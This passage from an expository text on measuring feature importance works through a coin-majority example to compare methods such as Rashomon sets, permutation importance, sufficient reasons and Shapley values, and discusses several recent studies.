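Shah and Peters respond with a test that predicts X from S and Y from S, multiplies the two prediction errors for each data point, and checks whether the average product is zero. The test is valid if both predictions improve fast enough as the sample grows. This assumption is easier to judge because statisticians have plenty of experience with prediction. But the test can miss some dependencies completely. In the exclusive-or example, the errors have the same sign when S is 0 and opposite signs when S is 1, so the products average out to zero even though X provides a full bit of information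 about Y once S is known.

### A test with tabular foundation models

When the assumptions are hard to check, simulations with a known core are a useful alternative. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (Yasenov and Adams-Cohen, 2026) reports one that uses *tabular foundation models*. These pretrained models take a new table's labeled rows as context and predict further cases without being fitted to that table. Leaving out a feature only requires deleting its column from the context.

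They compared two such models, TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2, with three versions of boosted trees and with the elastic net, a relative of the lasso. The tables had 200 or 1,000 rows and 10 or 50 features. Some features, called signals, affected the outcome directly. Others were paired with a signal, either as redundant features or as proxies. In a redundant pair, the outcome depended on the average of the two features. A proxy was correlated with its signal but had no effect on the outcome, so it served as an imitator. The correlation within pairs was 0, 0.5 or 0.9. The remaining 60% of features were noise.

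With four kinds of outcome function, this gave 48 scenarios, and Yasenov and Adams-Cohen simulated each one 50 times. They removed features one at a time, ranked them by the increase in error on 2,000 new cases, and selected the top ones. The table shows what percentage of the selected features truly affected the outcome:

| Method | Linear | Threshold | Other nonlinear | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
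| TabPFN-3 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 89.6 | 81.9 |
| TabICLv2 | 98.5 | 97.1 | 91.2 | 81.5 |
| XGBoost | 93.9 | 94.3 | 90.3 | 78.9 |
| LightGBM | 95.4 | 95.5 | 90.7 | 80.5 |
| CatBoost | 95.0 | 95.5 | 90.8 | 82.9 |
| Elastic net | 99.5 | 97.3 | 51.7 | 36.5 |

The foundation models and the boosted trees were about equally good at this. The elastic net was excellent when the outcome was a weighted sum of features, as it assumes. When the outcome depended on products of features, it did hardly better than random selection, which would average about 35%.

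Models that predicted better did not reliably recover these features better. For interactions, CatBoost identified the right features about as often as TabPFN-3 did, although its avoidable prediction error was nearly twice as high. In the interaction scenario with 1,000 rows, 50 features and a correlation of 0.9, recovery averaged 75% for the boosted trees, about 67% for TabPFN-3 and 57% for TabICLv2.

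The foundation models had their clearest advantage in measuring how well each feature predicts by itself. For the other nonlinear outcomes, they identified 94.2% and 91.2% of the individually predictive features, compared with 77.4–84.5% for the boosted trees. But these figures measure predictive relevance, and proxies count as relevant by that measure. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen caution that the trees reused settings chosen for the full table, which may have disadvantaged them when only one feature was left.

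These percentages are probably higher than an analyst would achieve in practice. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen always selected as many features as actually affected the outcome, a number nobody knows for real data. All features followed bell curves, and each proxy imitated a single signal, so no proxy predicted the outcome better than the signal it imitated. The simulation didn't include an imitator like Z, which draws on several core features and predicts better than any of them.

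Yasenov and Adams-Cohen cite two related studies from 2025, by Hollmann and colleagues and by Kolberg and colleagues, that compared explanations of foundation models with those of older methods. The comparisons used real data and synthetic data with known informative features. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen distinguish between finding these known features, measuring how much each feature contributes in the population, and explaining a fitted model.

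## The variables a fitted model depends on

When an analyst removes a feature and refits the model, the new model can switch to other features, so the change in accuracy mostly reflects what the remaining data contain. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) points out that this method compares two models and therefore doesn't measure how much either one relies on the feature. To measure that, an analyst has to keep the fitted model and change its inputs.

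The two methods give different answers in the majority example. Removing coin A and refitting lowers accuracy by only 5 percentage points, because the new model can use Z. Keeping the rule that counts the coins and feeding it a fresh, unrelated toss in place of A lowers accuracy to 75%, because that rule doesn't use Z.

### Redrawing one feature

Nilsson and colleagues use this kind of replacement to define which features matter to a classifier g. A feature Xᵢ is *relevant to the classifier* if

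P(g(Xᵢ, Rᵢ) ≠ g(X′ᵢ, Rᵢ)) > 0,

where Rᵢ stands for all the other features and X′ᵢ is an independent draw from the same distribution as Xᵢ. In practice, this means taking a real case, replacing one feature's value with the value from another case chosen at random, and checking whether the output changes.

For the counting rule, tossing A again changes its value half the time, and the new value changes the output only when B and C disagree, which also happens half the time. The output therefore changes with probability 0.25. Redrawing Z never changes it. For the rule that outputs Z, redrawing Z changes the output half the time, and tossing any of the coins again never does. The model core is therefore {A, B, C} for the counting rule and {Z} for the rule that outputs Z.

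This definition doesn't involve the target Y, so a model's core can be useless for predicting Y. For example, if a badly fitted model outputs the result of an unrelated fourth coin, its core is that coin.

Another option is to calculate net information as before, but about the model's output instead of the target:

MI(g(X), Xᵢ | Rᵢ).

This version considers only inputs that occur. If each feature has finitely many values and every combination can occur, it picks out the same features as redrawing. Duplicates break the agreement. Suppose a table contains A, B, C and A′, an exact copy of A, and the model counts A, B and C and ignores A′:

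| Feature | Chance that a redraw changes the output | Net information about the output |
|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | 0 bits |
| A′ | 0% | 0 bits |
| B | 25% | 0.5 bits |
| C | 25% | 0.5 bits |

Net information misses A because A has an exact copy, A′. Its values would be the same for a model that used A′ and ignored A, so they can't show which copy a model uses. Redrawing can show this, but only by giving the model inputs that never occur, such as A = 1 with A′ = 0. The training data contain no such inputs, so the model's behavior on them may be an accident of how it was fitted.

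Fisher and colleagues propose a measure that avoids impossible inputs by redrawing a feature only among cases that have the same values for the other features. In their example, age and accumulated wealth both predict promotion, and an analyst wants to know how much a model relies on information that only wealth provides. They call the measure conditional, or "core", model reliance, but it is closer to net information than to the model core. It would show no reliance on coin A, since all cases with the same A′ also have the same A. Like conditional independence, it is hard to judge when features are continuous, because few cases match exactly.

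Redrawing features one at a time has its own limitation, because it can miss variables the model depends on. For example, suppose a model takes the majority vote of three exact copies of a single coin flip. Its output always equals that coin flip, but redrawing any one copy changes nothing because the other two still form a majority. By the definition above, no feature is relevant to this model. All three copies still belong to its core, since each one decides the output whenever the other two differ. An analyst would have to change two copies at once to discover this.

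### Models that agree on every case

If Z is an exact copy of the majority, a model that outputs Z and a model that counts the coins will agree on every toss, even though they have no features in common. No table of inputs and outputs can show which model produced it.

Many other rules would fit the same table. The four features have 16 combinations of values, but only eight can occur, because the coins fix Z. A rule can do anything on the other eight, so 2⁸ = 256 different rules agree with the majority on every real case. They differ in which features can change the output for at least one of the 16 combinations:

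| Features the rule depends on | Number of rules |
|---|---|
| Z only | 1 |
| A, B and C | 1 |
| Z and two coins | 9 |
| all four | 245 |

Only two of the 256 rules have one of the two data cores, {Z} or {A, B, C}, as their model core, so a fitted model can easily depend on more features than it needs.

An analyst who can run the model on invented inputs can learn more. The input A = B = C = 1 with Z = 0 distinguishes the rule that outputs Z from the rule that counts the coins, and testing all 16 inputs would identify which of the 256 rules the model uses. But 30 yes-or-no features have more than a billion combinations, so testing every combination soon becomes impractical.

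Near-copies cause a similar problem. If Z is wrong once in 1,000 tosses, the two rules disagree equally often, so a table of 500 tosses has about a 61% chance of containing no disagreement.

### Rashomon sets and model class reliance

This problem also arises with models that disagree on some cases. Statisticians use the term *Rashomon effect* for many models predicting about equally well in different ways. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film *Rashomon*, in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same encounter.

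To study the effect, Fisher and colleagues start with a class of models, a reference model and a tolerance ε. The *Rashomon set* contains every model in the class whose expected error is at most ε above that of the reference model. They measure a model's reliance on a feature as

MR = (error after redrawing the feature) / (ordinary error).

A value of 1 means no reliance, and a value of 2 means that the error doubles. If Z is wrong 10% of the time, the rule that outputs Z has an error of 0.1. Redrawing Z raises the error to 0.5, so the rule's reliance on Z is 5. The counting rule never errs, so its ratio is undefined, but Fisher and colleagues note that one can use the difference between the two errors instead.

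*Model class reliance* is the range of reliance on a feature across the models in the Rashomon set. If the upper end is low, no accurate model in the class relies heavily on the feature, and analysts can drop it with little loss of accuracy. A high lower end means that every accurate model in the class depends on the feature.

The set contains every possible rule on A, B, C and Z whose accuracy is within a chosen tolerance of the counting rule's. If the tolerance is below 5 percentage points, every rule in the set uses all three coins, because the best rule that omits one is 95% accurate. With a tolerance of 10 points, the set includes the rule that outputs Z. Reliance, measured as lost accuracy, then ranges from 0 to 25 points for each coin and from 0 to 40 points for Z, so no feature is essential to every rule in the set.

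Fisher and colleagues applied the method to COMPAS, a commercial tool with secret workings that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending. Using records of 3,373 defendants from Broward County, Florida, they fitted flexible models to predict the COMPAS score itself. Among models whose error was at most about 10% above the reference model's, reliance on race and sex ranged from 1.00 to 1.56, while reliance on age, number of prior offenses and whether the charge was a felony ranged from 1.77 to 3.61.

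They conclude that race and sex have between no role and a modest role in the score. This assumes that at least one of their accurate models relies on these features as much as COMPAS does, whether COMPAS uses them directly or through stand-ins missing from the data. The assumption isn't unreasonable for such a broad class of models, but the published scores can't confirm it.

They could bound these ranges for linear models and for kernel models, the flexible type they used for COMPAS, but described the problem as open for neural networks. Other researchers often fit many models and keep the accurate ones. This sample can miss the extremes, so the true range is at least as wide as the sample's.

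### How much accurate models disagree

Recent studies find that the disagreement can be large, but its size depends on the data, the type of model and the measure of importance.

*CASHomon Sets* (Ewald, Binder and colleagues, 2026) compared near-optimal decision trees with a broader collection that also included boosted trees, neural networks, support vector machines and linear models. On a version of the COMPAS data with only yes-or-no features, two features each ranged from having no importance in some trees to being the most important feature in others. In most models in the broader collection, one of those two features had between 25% and 60% of the importance of the model's top feature. Both features are derived from the defendant's number of prior offenses, so some trees may have used one in place of the other. Someone who saw only one tree would not know that this substitution was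 possible.

The features that matter most to the best decision tree can differ from those that matter most across slightly worse trees. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) ranks features by how much the best achievable trees deteriorate without each one, first using the single best tree and then the best 10,000. The rank correlation between the two orders, which would be 1 if they were identical, was 0.71 on a diabetes dataset, 0.02 on another and −0.22 on a third. Using the best 100 trees instead of the single best to compare with the 10,000 raised the last figure to 0.64.

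Ordinary settings can also affect which features rank highest. In *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, Bensmail (2025) fitted 10,000 logistic regressions to distinguish tumors from normal tissue, using 100 strengths of a penalty on large weights and 100 ways of splitting the patients into training and test groups. The most and least strongly penalized models differed in mean accuracy by only 0.21 percentage points. The gene HMGCS2 was among the top 50 genes of the most strongly penalized models in 73 of the 100 splits, but never among the top 50 of the least penalized ones. The gene CCK was among the top 50 in 2 splits for the most strongly penalized models and in 87 for the least penalized ones.

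Unlike the lasso penalty, the penalty in this study shrinks weights without making them exactly zero. Almost every gene therefore belongs to the core of all 10,000 models, and the models differ only in how much they rely on each gene. For models like these, a list of core features would be accurate but nearly useless, so an analyst also needs to measure that reliance.

Researchers often average importance scores over many models to get a more stable list of features. Bensmail simulated this for 50 analysts, each with their own set of penalties. For 43 of them, the averaged top-50 list combined genes from the two ends of the penalty range more fully than any single model that analyst had fitted. In a reconstruction of a published biomarker study, the closest of 20 refitted models shared only 23 of the 50 genes on the averaged list. An average can describe a decision process that none of the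 models uses, though it may still summarize the group well.

A broader comparison gives more mixed results. Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues (2026), in *Equally Good, Yet Different*, used AutoGluon and H2O, two systems that automatically fit many models, on 28 datasets. They were worried about *x-hacking*, in which someone picks an accurate model because they like its explanation. Their score for each dataset was 1 minus the largest share of near-optimal models that ranked the same feature among their most important few. For AutoGluon, the score was close to 0 on most datasets at small tolerances, while for H2O it was markedly higher and more variable.

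A score of 0 is only limited evidence of agreement, because ten credit models could all have income among their top five features, agree on nothing else, and still score 0. Woźnica and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that the explanation cannot be manipulated at that score. They also used a different importance measure for H2O's neural networks than for the other models, which may explain part of the gap between the systems.

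The choice of importance measure can change which models seem alike. In *Evaluation of Rashomon Sets for Determination of Stable and Plausible Model Explanations*, Kaden, Karimi and colleagues trained 100 very small neural networks on each of three datasets and grouped those of similar accuracy by the features they relied on. They found two or three groups per dataset with each of two importance measures, but the two groupings agreed only weakly, scoring between 0.07 and 0.26 on an index where 1 means identical groups and 0 means chance agreement.

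In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) argue that some of this disagreement is unavoidable. Suppose two equally good models rank a pair of features in opposite orders. A ranking that is correct for each model has to change when retraining produces the other one, and the only way to give both models the same ranking is to declare a tie. The argument is correct, but it doesn't show how often real models reverse their rankings. Caraker and colleagues report unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets, but this figure comes from a preprint and needs independent confirmation.

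### Sufficient reasons for a single decision

A model may depend on a feature in general without needing it for a particular decision. A *sufficient reason*, or *abductive explanation*, is a set of feature values from one case that guarantees the model's decision whatever values the other features take. Removing any value from the set would break that guarantee.

For the counting rule at A = B = C = 1, there are three sufficient reasons:

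- A = 1 and B = 1
- A = 1 and C = 1
- B = 1 and C = 1

A feature is *necessary* for a decision if it appears in every sufficient reason. When A = B = C = 1, any two of the coins determine the majority, so no particular coin is necessary. When A = B = 1 and C = 0, the only sufficient reason is A = 1 and B = 1, so A and B are both necessary.

A feature is necessary exactly when changing it alone, with all the other features held at their actual values, can change the decision. In that case the other features are not sufficient without it, so every sufficient reason must include it. If the decision can't change, the other features are already sufficient. A coin is therefore necessary for the counting rule exactly when the other two differ, which happens in half of all tosses. In the quarter of tosses where all three coins match, none is necessary.

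A sufficient reason normally has to guarantee the decision whatever the other features are, even in combinations that never occur. If an analyst considers only real inputs, the sufficient reasons can change. When Z is an exact copy of the majority, every real input with Z = 1 has a majority of 1, so Z = 1 becomes a sufficient reason for the counting rule's decision even though the rule never uses Z. At A = B = 1 and C = 0, Z = 1 is then one sufficient reason and the two coins A and B together are another. Because these two reasons share no feature, neither A nor B is necessary any longer.

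The restriction can still be useful. With the four yes-or-no color columns, for example, it seems pointless to ask what a model would do with an object that is both red and blue. But under the restriction, a sufficient reason no longer shows which columns the model uses. Sufficiency also allows no exceptions, so if Z is wrong even once in a million tosses, Z = 1 is no longer sufficient.

### Finding sufficient reasons with a solver

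Sonna, Momo and Grastien (2026), in *Formal Abductive Explanations for Navigating Mental Health Help-Seeking and Diversity*, use a standard procedure to find one sufficient reason:

1. Start with all the feature values of the case.
2. Free one feature, so that it can take any value.
3. Ask whether any input that matches the remaining fixed values gets a different decision.
4. If such an input exists, fix the feature again. Otherwise leave it free.
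5. Repeat this for each of the other features.

At A = B = C = 1, the procedure frees A first, and B and C still determine the majority. It then tries to free B, but C alone isn't enough, so B stays fixed. C stays fixed for the same reason, leaving B = 1 and C = 1. Starting with C instead would leave A = 1 and B = 1. The order of the features determines which valid reason the procedure finds.

The third step is the difficult one. Sonna and colleagues translated a small neural network into logical and arithmetic formulas, one for each neuron, and gave them to a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying all the formulas at once. If the solver proves that no such values exist, the guarantee covers every possible input, which a test on sample inputs could not provide.

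One network predicts whether people who work in technology seek treatment for their mental health, based on 19 yes-or-no answers. For one person, eight answers were enough for the network to predict treatment, including a family history of mental health problems and being comfortable discussing mental health with coworkers. None of the 2,048 possible combinations of the other 11 answers would change the prediction.

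A computer could check all 524,288 possible inputs to this network without a solver, but this isn't feasible for larger networks. A common type of neuron outputs either zero or a weighted sum of its inputs, and a solver may have to consider both possibilities for each neuron. With 50 such neurons, there can be about 10¹⁵ combinations, although good solvers rule out many at once.

Finding the *smallest* sufficient reason is harder still. In 2020, Pablo Barceló and colleagues proved that the task is easy for linear classifiers, but that for neural networks it belongs to a class of problems that computer scientists believe are harder than NP-complete problems.

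Researchers have found ways to handle somewhat larger networks. In 2025 Shahaf Bassan and colleagues described a method that first builds a much smaller, simplified network, designed so that any set of features sufficient for it is also sufficient for the original. If the simplified network is too crude to give a useful answer, the method gradually enlarges it. Much of the work on image classifiers also lets the freed pixels change only slightly, which makes the problem easier to solve but weakens the guarantee. Even with these shortcuts, the networks tested are tiny compared with current language models.

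### Counting the decisions that need a feature

Sonna and colleagues also counted how many of the network's 1,257 decisions had no sufficient reason without a given feature. They call such a feature critical for the decision, which is the same as necessary. The table shows the four features with the highest totals and the one with the lowest:

| Feature | Necessary when the network predicts no treatment | Necessary when it predicts treatment | Share of all decisions |
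|---|---|---|---|
| Family history of mental health problems | 422 | 205 | 50% |
| Gender | 290 | 103 | 31% |
| Comfortable discussing mental health with coworkers | 92 | 277 | 29% |
| Has seen coworkers face negative consequences | 273 | 88 | 29% |
| Believes the employer takes mental health as seriously as physical health | 56 | 63 | 9% |

Each of the 19 features was necessary for at least 119 decisions, so the model core contains all of them. The counts are much more informative than the list of core features because they show how often each feature determines the outcome and in which direction.

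These counts are easy to reproduce because the features are yes-or-no. To test whether a feature is necessary, one flips its answer, runs the network again, and checks whether the prediction changes. This needs no solver, so the same count would be feasible for a far larger model. Gender, for instance, was necessary for 393 people, meaning that changing only the gender entry would reverse the network's prediction for each of them.

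Sonna and colleagues call a decision biased if gender is necessary for it. By that standard, 69% of the decisions were unbiased. This is a useful check for direct dependence on gender, but it can't detect dependence through a proxy. If the table had a second column that duplicated gender, and the network used only that column, the original gender entry would never be necessary and every decision would count as unbiased.

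A low count also doesn't prove that a model ignores a feature. For example, if a model takes the majority vote of three exact copies of a coin flip's result, every count is zero.

The paper also suggests that its explanations could help direct interventions at the true factors behind the predictions. That goes beyond the evidence, because the counts describe a network that is 74% accurate, and a feature that changes the network's prediction does not necessarily affect whether a person seeks help.

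### Sufficient input subsets

For large networks, an approach that takes less computation is to hide most of the input and check whether the model still makes the same decision. In 2019 Brandon Carter and colleagues proposed *sufficient input subsets*, which are minimal sets of feature values that keep the model's confidence above a chosen threshold when every other feature has a neutral value, such as its average. Their procedure hides features one at a time, always choosing the feature whose loss reduces confidence the least. It then restores them in reverse order until confidence is back above the threshold.

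This only requires running the model, so it works for networks that are too large for a solver. But it tests only one replacement for the hidden features, whereas a sufficient reason has to hold for every value they could take.

The choice of neutral value can change which variables seem sufficient. Suppose a model adds up the coins A, B and C and outputs 1 if the total is above 1.5. At A = B = C = 1, an analyst hides B and C by setting both to their average of 0.5. The total is 2, so A = 1 alone seems sufficient. If the analyst uses 0 instead, the total is only 1, so the subset needs a second coin. The second answer happens to match the true sufficient reasons, but the analyst could not tell from the procedure which neutral value to trust.

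In 2021 Carter and colleagues applied the idea to image classifiers. Networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, made confident predictions even with 95% of each image hidden. That left about 51 of the 1,024 pixels, and people couldn't recognize anything meaningful in them. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, pixels near the border of an image could be enough for a confident prediction.

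To test whether hiding so much of an image simply confuses the network, Carter and colleagues trained new networks on the small pixel subsets alone. These networks also classified test images accurately, so the pixels contain real information about the categories in these collections, even though they don't show a recognizable object. A network that relies on them can score well on photographs from the same collection and still fail on photographs from elsewhere.

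## What attribution scores report

Sufficient reasons and sufficient input subsets identify features without measuring their importance. Most software for explaining models instead produces *attribution scores*, which rate each feature's importance numerically, either to the model as a whole or to a single output. The common scores disagree about features like Z. In the coin calculations that follow, some of them rank Z first even though changing Z never changes the output, because every model outputs the majority of A, B and C for every possible input.

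### Impurity importance and equivalent trees

Decision trees have a built-in score, of the kind that Mukhopadhyay's infograms use for relevance. *Impurity* measures how mixed the outcomes in a group of cases are, and the score credits each reduction in impurity to the feature that the tree used to split the group:

importance of Xⱼ = Σ (share of all cases in the group) × (impurity before the split − average impurity after it),

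where the sum runs over all the splits on Xⱼ. The impurity can be the entropy or the *Gini index*, which for a yes-or-no target is 2p(1 − p), with p the share of positive cases.

Standard tree-building algorithms are greedy, meaning they always choose the split that reduces impurity the most. Given a long table of tosses, such an algorithm starts with Z, which removes 0.531 of the 1 bit of entropy. Z is sometimes wrong, so both groups still contain mixed outcomes, and the algorithm then splits them by the coins. If it continues until every group is pure, the finished tree gives the correct majority for all 16 combinations of A, B, C and Z. Its output doesn't depend on Z, yet Z has 53% of the total importance, or 64% with the Gini index.

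Another tree could compute the same function by testing only the coins. If both trees test the coins in the same order on every branch, their entropy-based scores are:

| Feature | Tree that tests Z first | Tree that tests only the coins |
|---|---|---|
| Z | 53% | 0% |
| First coin tested | 7% | 19% |
| Second coin tested | 16% | 31% |
| Third coin tested | 23% | 50% |

The two trees give the same output for every input, and each coin counts equally toward the majority. The scores differ because they measure how much each feature helped sort the training cases at the point where the tree tested it.

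*Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (McTavish, Boner and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem. Its simplest example has two fair coins and a target that is 1 only if both coins show 1. A tree can test either coin first, and the coin it tests second gets twice the Gini importance of the first. The paper also tests a target that is 1 only if ten features are all 1, with two useless features added to the table. In three trees that computed the same function, the ten features had very different scores, and some scored almost as low as the useless ones.

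McTavish and colleagues detect such trees by rewriting each one as a minimal logical formula, which is the same for any two trees that always agree. They applied this to Rashomon sets of nearly optimal trees. On the COMPAS data, the set contained an average of 12,785 trees but only 2,135 different functions. On a dataset about shopping coupons, 666 trees reduced to 55 functions. An average over all the trees therefore gives extra weight to any function that has many tree forms. In a simulation with known importances, removing the repeats reduced the error in the importance estimates by a little over a fifth.

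### Permutation importance and impossible inputs

Permutation importance, which the statistician Leo Breiman introduced in 2001, depends only on a model's outputs. The analyst shuffles one feature's values among the cases and takes the difference between the two errors that Fisher and colleagues compare as a ratio:

importance of Xⱼ = (average error with Xⱼ shuffled) − (average error on the original data).

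Shuffling a coin costs 25 percentage points of accuracy, and shuffling Z costs nothing. Both trees in the table get these same scores.

However, shuffling also breaks a feature's connection to the other features. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, give the example of a model that takes both gender and pregnancy as inputs. To score pregnancy, the analyst would have to run the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women.

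Hooker and Mentch simulated 2,000 cases in which the target was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. Five features had a weight of 1, and two of them had a correlation of 0.9 with each other. All five should have tied in importance, and in a fitted linear model they did. But in random forests and neural networks, the correlated pair ranked above the other three, and often above a feature with a weight of 1.2.

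A smaller simulation showed why. The target depended only on x₁, but x₂ was strongly correlated with x₁. Almost no cases combined a high value of one feature with a low value of the other, so the forest had to extrapolate for those combinations. Some of its trees based their predictions on cases with a similar x₁, and others on cases with a similar x₂. Shuffling either feature produces many of these rare combinations, for which x₂ does affect the forest's output.

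The score isn't mistaken about what the model core contains, because the forest's output does change with x₂. But the change happens at inputs that rarely occur, so the score exaggerates how much x₂ matters to the forest's predictions in practice.

In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) propose restricting the shuffle. One of their methods converts each feature to a bell-curve scale, predicts it from the others, shuffles only the prediction errors, and converts the result back, which keeps the new values within the observed range. They prove that the new cases follow the original distribution if a Gaussian copula describes how the features depend on each other.

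Restricting the shuffle also changes what the score measures. Suppose an analyst redraws coin A only among tosses with the same B, C and Z. The output can change only when B and C differ. In those tosses, the old and new values of A each match Z 90% of the time, so they differ from each other 18% of the time. Accuracy falls by 9 points instead of 25, because the new value of A preserves whatever can be predicted about the old one from Z. As Borgonovo and colleagues acknowledge, a feature's restricted score measures the information found in that feature but not in the others.

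That brings it close to leaving the feature out and refitting. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2025) shows that, with squared error and the best possible model, the restricted shuffle gives twice the score that refitting does. In the coin example, the restricted shuffle raises the squared error by 0.09. The best model without coin A, which outputs a probability of 0.9 or 0.1 when B and C differ, has a squared error of 0.045. For a poorly fitted model, the two methods can give very different scores.

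### Shapley values for a single decision

In 1953, the economist Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee popularized its use for explaining models in 2017, with a method and software package called SHAP. In SHAP, the features are the players, and the payoff is the difference between the model's output for one case and its average output.

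Imagine revealing the features of the case one at a time. Let v(S) be the model's expected output when only the features in S are known. The Shapley value of feature j is the average change in v when j is revealed:

φⱼ = (1/M!) Σ [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all M! orders in which M features can appear, and S is the set of features that come before j.

Shapley proved that this is the only rule with the following four properties. The values add up to the whole payoff. Two players who always contribute the same amount get the same value. A player who never changes v gets zero. If two games are added together, each player's values add too. These properties apply to a given v, so they don't determine how to get v from a model.

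That choice matters because a model needs a value for every feature, including the ones not yet revealed. There are two common ways to fill them in. The *conditional* version draws the absent features from their distribution given the known values. The *independent* version draws them from their ordinary distribution, as if the known values had no bearing on them. (Many papers call these versions observational and interventional.)

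Take the case A = B = C = Z = 1, where the model outputs 1. The expected outputs are:

| Features known to be 1 | Conditional version | Independent version |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| one coin | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Z | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| one coin and Z | 0.964 | 0.75 |
| at least two coins, with or without Z | 1 | 1 |

Z is equally likely to come first, second, third or fourth. In the conditional version, it raises the expected output by 0.4 when it comes first. When it comes second it follows a single coin and raises the expected output from 0.75 to 0.964, a gain of 0.214. When it comes third or fourth, at least two coins are already known and there is nothing left to gain. The Shapley value of Z is therefore

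(0.4 + 0.214 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.154.

The four values must add up to 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The three coins are interchangeable, so each gets (0.5 − 0.154) / 3 = 0.115, which is less than the 0.154 assigned to the only feature the model ignores.

In the independent version, revealing Z never changes the expected output, so Z gets 0. The first coin revealed adds 0.25, the second adds 0.25 and the third adds nothing, so each coin gets an average of 0.167.

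The conditional version gives an even stranger result when Z is wrong. At A = B = C = 1 and Z = 0, the Shapley value of Z is −0.225, as if Z had lowered the output.

Shapley values also have an advantage over permutation importance because computing them involves changing several features at once. For example, if a model takes the majority vote of three exact copies of one coin flip, every permutation score is zero, but each copy has an independent Shapley value of 0.167 when all three show 1.

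### The dispute over absent features

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations, but these are hard to compute, so they approximated them by treating the features as independent. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue that this approximation is the right definition, and that attempts to bring it closer to the conditional expectations made it worse.

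The main example is a model that outputs x₁ and ignores x₂, in data where the two are always equal. At x₁ = x₂ = 1, the conditional version gives 0.25 to each feature, while the independent version gives 0.5 to x₁ and 0 to x₂.

The argument is causal but requires no knowledge of causes in the outside world. It rests on a distinction between a person's real attributes and the numbers entered into the program. A person's age may influence their income, but typing a different age into the program doesn't change the income field. The entered numbers cause the output, so to find the effect of one of them, an analyst should set it and leave the distribution of the others unchanged, as the independent version does.

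Like permutation, the independent version pairs the known values with unrelated values of the other features, so it can run the model on unrealistic cases such as pregnant men. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) concludes that both versions have serious problems; the conditional one requires the analyst to model how all the features depend on each other. The paper also describes a disagreement about whether a score should include indirect influence, where a feature the model never uses gets credit because it is associated with features the model does use. Some researchers want scores to include it, while others regard such credit as a paradox.

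Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, answer that each version suits a different purpose. The independent version is true to the model and the conditional version is true to the data. To illustrate the difference, they used health records from 25,535 people to train a linear model that predicts death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. The independent version gave no credit to body mass index, which was in the records but not in the model. The conditional version did give it credit, because body mass index correlates with the features in the model. Chen and colleagues point out that the conditional version could therefore help an auditor find out whether a model depends indirectly on a sensitive feature that its designers left out.

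They also ran an experiment for each purpose. For the first, they fitted a model of loan defaults and imagined applicants who want to lower their predicted risk. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and replaced them one by one with the feature's average, starting with the highest-ranked. The predicted risk fell much faster when the ranking used independent Shapley values.

That outcome was certain in advance. In a linear model, a feature's independent Shapley value is its weight times its distance from the average, βⱼ(xⱼ − μⱼ), which is exactly how much the prediction drops when the feature moves to its average. The experiment illustrates well what the score measures, but it is a weak test. It also treats features as freely adjustable, whereas real applicants can't change their age and may not be able to change one financial fact without affecting others.

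The second experiment used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukemia patients. Chen and colleagues picked 40 genes at random, simulated a drug response as the sum of their activity plus noise, and fitted a lasso. Ranking genes by conditional Shapley values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by independent Shapley values. The lasso tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest, so some of the 40 genes had no weight in the model but still received credit under the conditional values.

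However, the elastic net, which spreads weight across correlated genes, did about as well with independent Shapley values. It took seconds to fit, while estimating the conditional values took six hours. Spreading credit also helps only if the genes the lasso dropped are as likely to be true ones as the genes it kept. In the coin example, spreading credit gives the most to an imitator.

The dispute has a simple core that no better formula can remove. Suppose Z is an exact copy of the majority, and compare a model that outputs Z with one that counts the coins. A user might reasonably ask for two things:

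- A feature gets a score of zero if and only if the model's output never depends on it.
- Two models that agree on every input that can occur get the same scores.

Z must then have a nonzero score in one model and zero in the other, yet the two models must have the same scores, so no method can meet both requirements. The independent version drops the second requirement, and the conditional version drops the first.

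*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third version for people who want to explain effects in the outside world. It treats revealing a feature as setting its value, and lets that change affect any other features the first one causes. If education raises income and a model uses only income, education gets credit for its indirect effect. In the majority example, setting Z does nothing to the coins, so Z gets 0 and each coin gets 0.167, as in the independent version. The drawback is that someone has to know the causal relations between the features. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) notes that the approach of Janzing and colleagues avoids this requirement.

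Researchers have not agreed on how to fill in absent features when computing Shapley values. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice a source of controversy, and it places several of the main papers on the opposite side from where Chen and colleagues put them. Anyone reading a Shapley value therefore needs to check which method the software used, because the label "SHAP" doesn't specify it.

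### Credit for features in no sufficient reason

Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva raise a different objection, which applies even when all the features are independent. They argue that a Shapley value will mislead people if it gives importance to a feature that appears in no sufficient reason for the decision.

The majority example is a mild case of this. At A = B = 1 and C = 0, the independent Shapley values are 0.333 for A and B each and −0.167 for C, although C appears in no sufficient reason. The conditional Shapley values are worse, because when Z = 1 they are 0.244 for Z and only 0.192 for A and B each, although both coins are necessary for the decision.

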